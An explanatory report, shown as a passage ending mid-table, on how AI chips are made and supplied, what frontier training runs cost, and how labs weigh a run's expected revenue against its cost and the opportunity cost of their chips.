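# How a chip-supply shock would affect frontier AI training, and how labs decide which runs they can afford

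## What does training a frontier AI model need, and where do the chips come from?

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models available at its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised processors called AI chips. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Their designs differ, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, and most of its factories are in Taiwan.

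A lab has to commit to most of the chips for a new model before it knows what the model will earn. To judge whether a lab should pay for a given training run, or to predict how a halt in new chips would affect the lab and AI progress generally, we need some idea of what labs do with their chips and how the chips reach them.

### Training, experiments and inference

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers in many small steps to improve the model's outputs. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the adjustments. The term "final training run" refers to the run or runs that produce the released model. Inference means running the finished model, mainly to serve customers.

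Labs also use a great deal of computing capacity ("compute") on work that customers never see. They test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. This work and the final training runs together make up a lab's R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates were 12.3% and 22.6%. The sample is only three companies, and the margins of error are wide. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations the chips perform.

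Labs use the same chips for inference and R&D. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. If the 2024 pattern held in 2025, final training runs took about 5% of OpenAI's compute. A lab that runs short of chips can therefore cut experiments or inference before it cuts the final run, although either cut has drawbacks.

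### From chips to FLOP

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP (floating-point operation). Four quantities fix the total:

run size in FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Peak speed is the maximum number of FLOP per second that a chip can perform. For Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, it is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ when the chip works with 16-bit numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement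 learning because much of that stage consists of inference, which uses the chips less fully.

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 H100s at 30% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The run would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on public record as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To match it, the lab would need about 217,000 chips for 90 days or 100,000 chips for about 195 days. So a lab with too few chips can still make a large run, but it gets the model later and ties up its chips for longer.

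Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to faster chips and 33% to longer runs, according to an analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. About two-thirds of the growth came from more or faster chips, both of which depend on new supply.

Labs own or rent many different chips, so it helps to measure them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit reflects only peak speed, two clusters with the same rating can differ in memory and networking, and therefore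 in utilisation.

### One chip's journey

Chips designed by Nvidia provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three other American firms, Google, Amazon and AMD, also design AI chips, as does China's Huawei. These firms send their designs to TSMC for manufacturing, except Huawei, which has had to develop a separate manufacturing chain.

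TSMC prints the circuits that do the arithmetic onto silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into logic dies. To print the finest features, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC makes a logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

Expanding this stage takes years. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a new factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Construction of the company's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but volume production will start only in the second half of 2027. Two more fabs for the same 3-nanometre process, the generation that most new AI chips use, should start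 production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC can convert older production lines and get more wafers from existing ones. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) identifies cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area where the machines stand, as the limit on faster growth.

A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked memory chips, supplies that data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. HBM accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Memory makers can shift production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. In early 2026 ordinary memory had also become about as profitable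 as HBM, or more so, which gave them less reason to switch. To increase output further, they must build cleanrooms, as TSMC does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

Packaging joins the memory and logic chips about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than conventional packaging. TSMC dominates this step too, though it outsources some of the work to firms such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor. Intel offers a rival process.

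Packaging has grown much faster than wafer production, with capacity roughly doubling each year. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce, a market researcher cited in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. Even so, Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* in July 2026 that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

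The finished chips then go into servers. Nvidia sells eight-GPU systems and racks that link 72 GPUs, according to AIMultiple. These also need ordinary processors and networking chips. Many of the newest of these use the same 3-nanometre wafers as the AI chips, so building servers adds to demand on TSMC.

Finally, the chips need a data centre with enough electricity. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because servers, networking and cooling need power too. A cluster of 100,000 such chips therefore needs about 200 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

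A site with power available can grow in months. Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, went from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres. When power or buildings are late, chips sit in storage. TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure this doesn't happen to the chips it makes.

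### Stock and flow

Labs train models on the compute stock, which is the total capacity of chips installed and working at a given moment. Factories determine the flow, which is the capacity of new chips that arrive over a period, such as a year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That figure is somewhat higher than the installed stock because it counts deliveries. The capacity sold each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, so most of the stock is new. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year and no chip wears out, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all capacity ever sold, and the latest two years' chips 84%.

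An interruption to the flow of new chips leaves a lab's existing stock in place. For example, a lab might have 100 units of compute and plan to have 250 a year later. If no chips arrive all year, it still has 100 units and can train everything it could before, but it ends the year 60% below its plan. If half the expected chips arrive, it has 175 units, 30% below its plan. The harm is lost growth, and it gets worse with each further year of interruption.

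Chips also stay useful for years. For leading chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Newer chips kept arriving during that period, so labs would presumably use their old ones for longer if replacements stopped.

Given the production times above, a halt in wafer production would also take about 16 weeks to start affecting chip shipments, and a halt in packaging would take about eight. Any inventory that Nvidia or AMD held would lengthen these delays.

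A lab's access to existing chips depends on who controls them. Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million. The five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million, well under half of the world total. In principle, a lab could make up for some missing new chips by outbidding other users of existing ones.

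### Shortages and shocks

AI chips were in short supply throughout 2026, but this was a shortage rather than a shock, because supply was still growing, though more slowly than demand. Wei said in June 2026 that customer demand had outstripped what TSMC could supply, as Wang reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). TSMC had misjudged how fast demand would grow. Its estimate of the equipment it needed for 2026 rose to 1.5 times the original figure within a quarter and stood at 1.9 times by July, according to a TSMC senior vice-president cited in Eastmoney's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026). TSMC's output kept rising during this time, and the company expected its revenue for the year to grow by slightly more than 40%.

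Sources disagree about which component is scarcest. Chiam and colleagues point to 3-nanometre wafers, TechSoda to HBM, and Wei's remark in July to packaging. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a chip needs all three, so a supplier gains little by building far ahead of the others. TSMC also plans its packaging capacity with the wafer shortage in mind.

A chip-supply shock is a sudden, large fall in the flow of new advanced chips, or in one group's access to them. The causes could be physical or political. A shock differs from a shortage, in which supply or access merely fails to rise as fast as buyers would like.

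In a shortage, AI chip designers can outbid other buyers of advanced wafers. They had plenty of room to do so in 2025, because the four largest US designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, provided that memory and packaging kept up. They expect this reserve to shrink, with AI taking just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Outbidding would help less if a shock stopped TSMC's fabs, because phone makers would lose their wafers too, and new fabs elsewhere would take years to fill the gap.

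A supply shock that hits only one group of buyers can leave more for the others. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. New American export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Memory factories kept running, and by the second half of 2025 the four large US chip designers had taken nearly all of the HBM supply, according to Epoch AI.

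## What does one frontier training run cost?

The cost of a frontier training run depends on which expenses are counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which calculates costs in three ways, estimates that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy. It estimates the cost of the final run at only about $40 million, which covers electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up.

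### Amortised cost, rental cost and development cost

A lab still has its chips when a run ends, but they have lost some value, because better chips have come out in the meantime. The amortised method charges the run for that loss. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which GPUs had been improving in performance per dollar. After one year a chip is worth about 72% of what it cost. Their formula is approximately:

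amortised hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value (0.14 × ln 10). The value per chip includes its share of the server and of the network that connects the servers. If a chip costs $40,000 on this basis and starts the run a year after purchase, it is worth about $29,000 at the start and loses about $1.07 in value per hour of training. Electricity is extra. On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

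The rental method is much simpler. It multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly rent on a cloud platform. Cottier and colleagues used the rent for a three-year commitment, because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below their public list prices.

Their third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. It takes more work, so they applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For staff costs, they estimated the pay of the contributors named in each model's paper and the share of their time spent on the model. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. For GPT-4, hardware for the whole of development cost about $90 million, more than twice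 the figure for the final run alone.

All three methods give rough figures. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for the amortised cost at 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so GPT-4's final run could have cost between $12 million and $160 million. The researchers could check their estimates against developers' own figures for only two models. Based on Meta's training log, OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, while the rental method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. Based on grant and energy records, BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, cost about $1.2 million. That is closer to the amortised estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million than to the rental estimate of $2 million.

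### Why rental prices gave twice the amortised figure

Across the frontier models in the study, cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on owning the hardware. Cottier and colleagues think the rental figures are too high, since most frontier developers own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. An overestimate is especially likely for Google, which makes its own TPUs. They estimate that a TPU cost Google about $5,000, roughly half the price of a GPU with the same performance.

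However, the amortised figure is too low, which explains part of the gap. It leaves out the data-centre building, the people who run and maintain it, and the interest on any loan that paid for the chips. A cloud company has to charge enough rent to cover all of these and its idle chips, and still make a profit. The negotiated rent is the best measure of what a lab pays if it rents, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. For a lab that owns its data centres, the full cost is probably between the two figures.

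The twofold difference is also only an average. For Grok 4, the largest run on public record, Epoch AI calculated the cost both ways and got $490 million each time. The rental estimate used a price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, which was about the cost of owning and powering an H100.

### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. They used 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Using rental prices instead gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year, so the choice of method affects the estimated cost of a single run far more than the trend. They calculated that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend continued.

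As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold in the 2024 study. The same page reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold estimate. The two estimates may differ largely because of the choice of models and years, since the 2024 study went back to 2016 and included models of every kind.

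The most expensive individual runs suggest slower growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost of a run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, after adjusting for inflation, or about 2-fold a year. On the 2.4-fold trend, the record would have been about $310 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and about $740 million a year later. Grok 4 cost well over the first figure but less than the second.

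This could mean that labs stopped making their runs much bigger, or that they stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their cost. The database doesn't show which, because it has cost estimates for only some models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even the database's "confident" estimates of training compute may be off by a factor of three in either direction. It is safest to say that the most expensive known runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that no run on public record had reached $1 billion by July 2026.

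### A worked example

Anyone with an estimate of a run's size can work out its rental cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second at about 40% utilisation of its 16-bit peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rent for an H100 in 2024 and 2025, the run would cost about $139 million.

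By late 2026 renting an H100 cost more, but there was no single market price. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions at specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
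| $2.00 (typical in 2024 and 2025) | $139 million |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $190 million |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $245 million |

The transaction price is the better guide to what a lab pays, since large customers don't pay list prices. But a lab that rents 100,000 chips for years may pay much less than the index.

Utilisation matters as much as price. If the chips reach only 30% of peak, the run takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs $257 million at $2.74. Outsiders rarely know a lab's utilisation. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which together imply 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Running at 30% of that peak would have nearly doubled the chip-hours and the cost. The 57% figure is high for a run of this size. xAI may have done some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the two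 estimates may be off, as Epoch AI cautions that its inputs rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

The rise in rents also exposes a weakness in the amortised method, which assumes that a chip steadily loses value as better ones appear. The H100 came out in 2022, yet it cost more to rent in October 2026 than it had two years earlier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rents in the spring of 2026 and attributed it to a surge in demand from AI companies. When new chips are scarce, old ones can hold or gain value, which an amortised estimate using the usual depreciation rate would not reflect.

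### Why the final run is a minority of the bill

The worked example covers one successful run and leaves out the rest of a lab's R&D compute. Even in older projects, that other work took a large share. BLOOM's final run used only 37% of the project's energy, and OPT-175B's developers put the project's total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run.

The best evidence about companies comes from Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, which compare each company's total spending on R&D compute over a year with the cost of the final runs behind the models it released.

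| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the filings both companies made before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. To find the matching final runs, Denain and Wu looked at models released in a window one quarter later than the period the totals cover, since a lab pays for a model's compute some months before release. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars with the formula above, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They sampled price and utilisation 50,000 times to estimate the range of possible costs.

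OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures included projections for the last quarter of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the research figure to $2 billion, which brings the 2024 total to $5 billion.

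GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The run cost $130 million if all three quantities were at the low end, or 3% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, and $1.2 billion if all were at the high end, or 24%. The exact share could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the final run is a minority of the spending even at the high end.

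The Chinese figures also have weaknesses. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. Excluding their final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, although the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's total covers only compute bought from other companies, not its own hardware. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning about two to five times as expensive.

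Three companies are too few to establish what determines the share. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally more on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax also collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train on. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's.

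These results imply total R&D spending of about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, well above the median factor of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues assumed. But Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the compute used to develop one particular model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on R&D compute in a year, including basic research and abandoned projects. The wider measure is the relevant one for a lab's annual budget. If a lab with OpenAI's 2024 spending pattern spent $190 million on final runs in a year, its R&D compute would cost about $2 billion. That is affordable for a company such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, but not for most others.

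### What a lab would save by cancelling a run

When a lab's managers decide whether to start a final training run, the lab can no longer recover much of what it has spent on the model, including the cost of completed experiments and the staff who designed them. The lab bears these sunk costs whether or not the run goes ahead, so they should not affect the decision.

For a lab that owns its chips, most of the hardware cost is sunk too, because the chips lose value even if they stand idle. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the construction cost is spread evenly over five years, operating expenses are about a tenth of the annual total. Grok 4's training run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumed. If xAI had cancelled the run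 and left the chips idle, it would have saved that much, or 5% to 13% of the run's stated $490 million cost.

A lab that rents is in much the same position if it has a take-or-pay contract, under which it pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Shorter contracts give the lab more freedom but cost more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data-centre companies charge per megawatt of capacity per year. The cloud company CoreWeave earned about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Anthropic and Google rented capacity from SpaceX under deals they could leave at 90 days' notice after an initial period, which the bank HSBC estimated at $22 million to $50 million.

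So when a lab goes ahead with a run, it gives up the chance to use the chips for something else, but rarely much cash. It could use the same chips to serve customers or run more experiments, or rent them out if its contract allowed. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. This doesn't appear in the lab's accounts, which record only what it paid.

A run's accounting cost and opportunity cost can be far apart. A run that occupies 100 megawatts of capacity for three months uses 25 megawatt-years. A lab with a five-year contract would record a cost of roughly $240 million to $470 million for it. If the lab could have rented out the same capacity at the short-term price of $40 million per megawatt-year, it gave up $1 billion in rent. That price is probably too high for such a large block, since a lab offering 100 megawatts at once might have to accept less. But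 even at half that price, the opportunity cost would exceed the accounting cost.

The opportunity cost can also quickly fall below the accounting cost. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, by nearly 30%, and that Anthropic handed some chips back. Brokers said that some AI start-ups were looking for tenants for servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. For a lab locked into the earlier, higher price, an extra training run in those weeks cost less than its accounts would suggest, because no one else would have paid as much for the chips.

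Rents are an imperfect guide even to opportunity cost, because a lab's best alternative may be to serve its own customers, whom it charges by the token, a short piece of text. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. A lab could therefore estimate quite different costs for the same run, depending on whether it compared the run with renting out its chips or with selling more tokens.

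A chip-supply shock would widen the gap between what a lab pays for a training run and the income it gives up by using the chips itself. A lab that had signed a five-year contract before the shock would keep paying the same rent. But other companies, unable to buy new chips, would offer more for existing ones, so the lab would give up more income with each run.

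## How does a lab decide whether a training run is worth its cost?

A training run is worth making if the lab expects the new model to earn more than the run costs, including what the chips would have earned in their best alternative use. Labs keep most of these calculations private, so the logic is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Company accounts, especially those Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing in November 2026, give some idea of how the calculations work out in practice.

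### The expected-value test

The simplest version of the test is:

expected gain = chance of success × revenue over the model's selling life × margin − cost of the programme

The selling life runs from the model's release until customers move to something newer. The model's contribution is the revenue left after the lab pays for inference, and the margin is that contribution as a share of revenue. The programme includes the final run and the experiments, data and staff behind the model. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许 reports that SemiAnalysis analysts estimated labs would spend over $10 billion on data in 2026.

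Suppose a programme costs $2 billion and has a 70% chance of producing a model that earns $6 billion in revenue. Inference takes 40% of that revenue, leaving a margin of 60%, or $3.6 billion. Multiplying by the 70% chance of success gives an expected contribution of $2.52 billion, $520 million more than the programme costs. The lab should go ahead, but it has little room for error. The expected gain disappears if the chance of success is below 56%, if the margin is below 48%, or if revenue is below $4.76 billion. If revenue were $4.76 billion, the $6 billion forecast would be 26% too high, an error a lab could easily make a year before release.

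The revenue in the formula should be the extra revenue the new model brings in. If the lab's existing model would have earned $2 billion over the same period, the new one adds only $4 billion, the expected contribution falls to $1.68 billion, and the programme loses money. But the existing model's sales would probably shrink as rivals released better models, so the lab has to forecast its revenue both with and without the run.

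The example also assumes that the model brings in $500 million a month in sales for twelve months. The table shows what happens to the same $2 billion programme when that assumption fails.

| Case | Contribution if the model succeeds | Expected contribution | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months of sales | $3.6 billion | $2.52 billion | +$0.52 billion |
| Release three months late, with the same end date | $2.7 billion | $1.89 billion | −$0.11 billion |
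| A rival's release forces a 30% price cut after month four | $2.4 billion | $1.68 billion | −$0.32 billion |
| Selling life of six months | $1.8 billion | $1.26 billion | −$0.74 billion |

The 30% price cut halves the lab's monthly contribution, from $300 million to $150 million, because revenue falls from $500 million to $350 million while the cost of inference stays at $200 million.

How much a delay costs the lab depends on why the model stops selling. If rivals' progress will make the model obsolete on a fixed date, each month of delay is a month of lost sales. If the lab would sell the model for twelve months whenever it launched, it loses much less, mainly the use of its chips for other work while they finish the run.

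Some models have been sold only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually expensive model, in February 2025 and removed it from its developer platform that July, though some ChatGPT subscribers kept access for longer. Competition can also slow a whole company's growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first to the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with others in practical use, and mentions OpenAI's Astra as an impressive competitor. He also notes claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. With several causes at work, one quarter's figures aren't enough to estimate how much revenue a single rival release takes away.

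An expected gain doesn't measure how much a loss would harm the company. The programme in the example has a 30% chance of earning nothing, a loss that a rich company could absorb but a start-up might not survive. The next section covers that risk.

### What the chips would earn otherwise

In practice, most of the hardware cost is sunk, so cancelling the run would not save the full $2 billion assumed in the test so far. The lab should instead count the chips at their opportunity cost.

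Suppose the lab must pay for $1.6 billion of the programme's compute regardless, and can still cancel only the other $400 million of spending. If the chips could instead contribute $2.4 billion by serving customers, the programme's real cost is that $2.4 billion plus the $400 million, or $2.8 billion. This exceeds its expected contribution of $2.52 billion, so the lab should sell inference instead. If a glut of chips has cut their alternative value to $1 billion, the real cost falls to $1.4 billion, and the programme is worth running even with a 40% chance of success. In either case, the lab must count the chips only once, at either their avoidable cost or their value elsewhere.

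A training run has a real opportunity cost only if the lab could use the chips for something else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cautions that a lab may not be able to move capacity to research when that capacity serves its models through a cloud partner. Anthropic, however, has spent years building software that assigns its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Such software makes it easier to find another use for a chip, and so makes the opportunity cost real.

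Experiments are also an alternative to a final run, and their value may be rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, the extra progress from one more unit of compute depends only on the ratio of labour (including work done by AI) to compute. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, a lab that buys compute until the last unit is just worth its price will keep that ratio constant. So if AI tools double its effective research labour, the lab should double its R&D compute too. Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on this exact equation. The intuition is that researchers with more ideas need more chips to test them, so a final training run has to compete with more experiments for compute.

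### Approving a run in stages

A lab can improve its odds of choosing a run that is worth its cost by first spending a small part of the budget on a series of small models. It uses them to predict how a much larger model would perform, then decides whether to start the final run.

The predictions rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute used to train it. A common form is:

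loss = a × C^b + c

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. While developing GPT-4, OpenAI modeled loss as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, a is a positive constant, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had fitted this curve to runs using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted the model's final loss from it.

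In an invented example, runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP reach losses of 2.10, 2.02 and 1.956. These points fit a curve with a floor of 1.70, where the part above the floor shrinks by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. Extending the curve to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP gives a loss of about 1.86. The three small runs together use about 1% of the large run's compute. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per H100-hour, they would cost about $2 million, compared with $190 million for the large run.

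The curve predicts loss, however, so the lab still has to guess which tasks a model with a loss of 1.86 could do and what people would pay for them. Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that this stage had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that Anthropic saw the same kind of scaling there as in pre-training, with performance on many tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much training adds 8 points to a test score, doubling the training adds only about 2.4. Labs may know these curves well for their own models, but outsiders can't check them.

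Even imperfect tests are valuable. Suppose the lab in the earlier example first spends $200 million on small runs, leaving $1.8 billion to spend if the results are good. If the small runs always revealed whether the model would succeed, the expected gain would be:

0.7 × ($3.6 billion − $1.8 billion) − $0.2 billion = $1.06 billion

That is about twice the gain from approving everything at once, because the lab avoids spending $1.8 billion on a failure. If the tests catch only two-thirds of failures and never reject a good model, the gain is still $880 million. This calculation assumes the lab can save the $1.8 billion or use the chips for something equally valuable. A lab gains much less from stopping if its chips are on a long contract and would then sit idle.

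Spending in stages also means that the chance of success needed to justify continuing falls as the programme goes on. Once the lab has spent $1.2 billion of its $2 billion, the remaining $800 million is worth spending if the chance of success is above 22%. A lab can therefore be right to finish a model that it would not have started had it known the odds.

The GPT-4 Technical Report documents the prediction step, but OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the final run had begun, so it can't have used the forecast to authorise that run. Labs plausibly make a formal go or no-go decision after the small runs, given how little those runs cost, but this is an inference, and it leaves open who decides and how good the forecast has to be.

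### Can every model be profitable while the company loses money?

AI labs have often spent more in a year than they earned, but Amodei argues that their models can still be good investments. A lab pays for a model mostly before release and earns the money back afterwards, when it is already paying for a bigger one. Its annual accounts therefore subtract the cost of the new model from the income from the old one.

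In an invented example, each model a lab trains costs four times as much as the one before and contributes twice its own cost in the year after training. The lab stops training new models in year five.

| Year | Spent on the new model | Contribution from the previous model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | – | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $16 billion | $8 billion | −$8 billion |
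| 4 | $64 billion | $32 billion | −$32 billion |
| 5 | – | $128 billion | +$128 billion |

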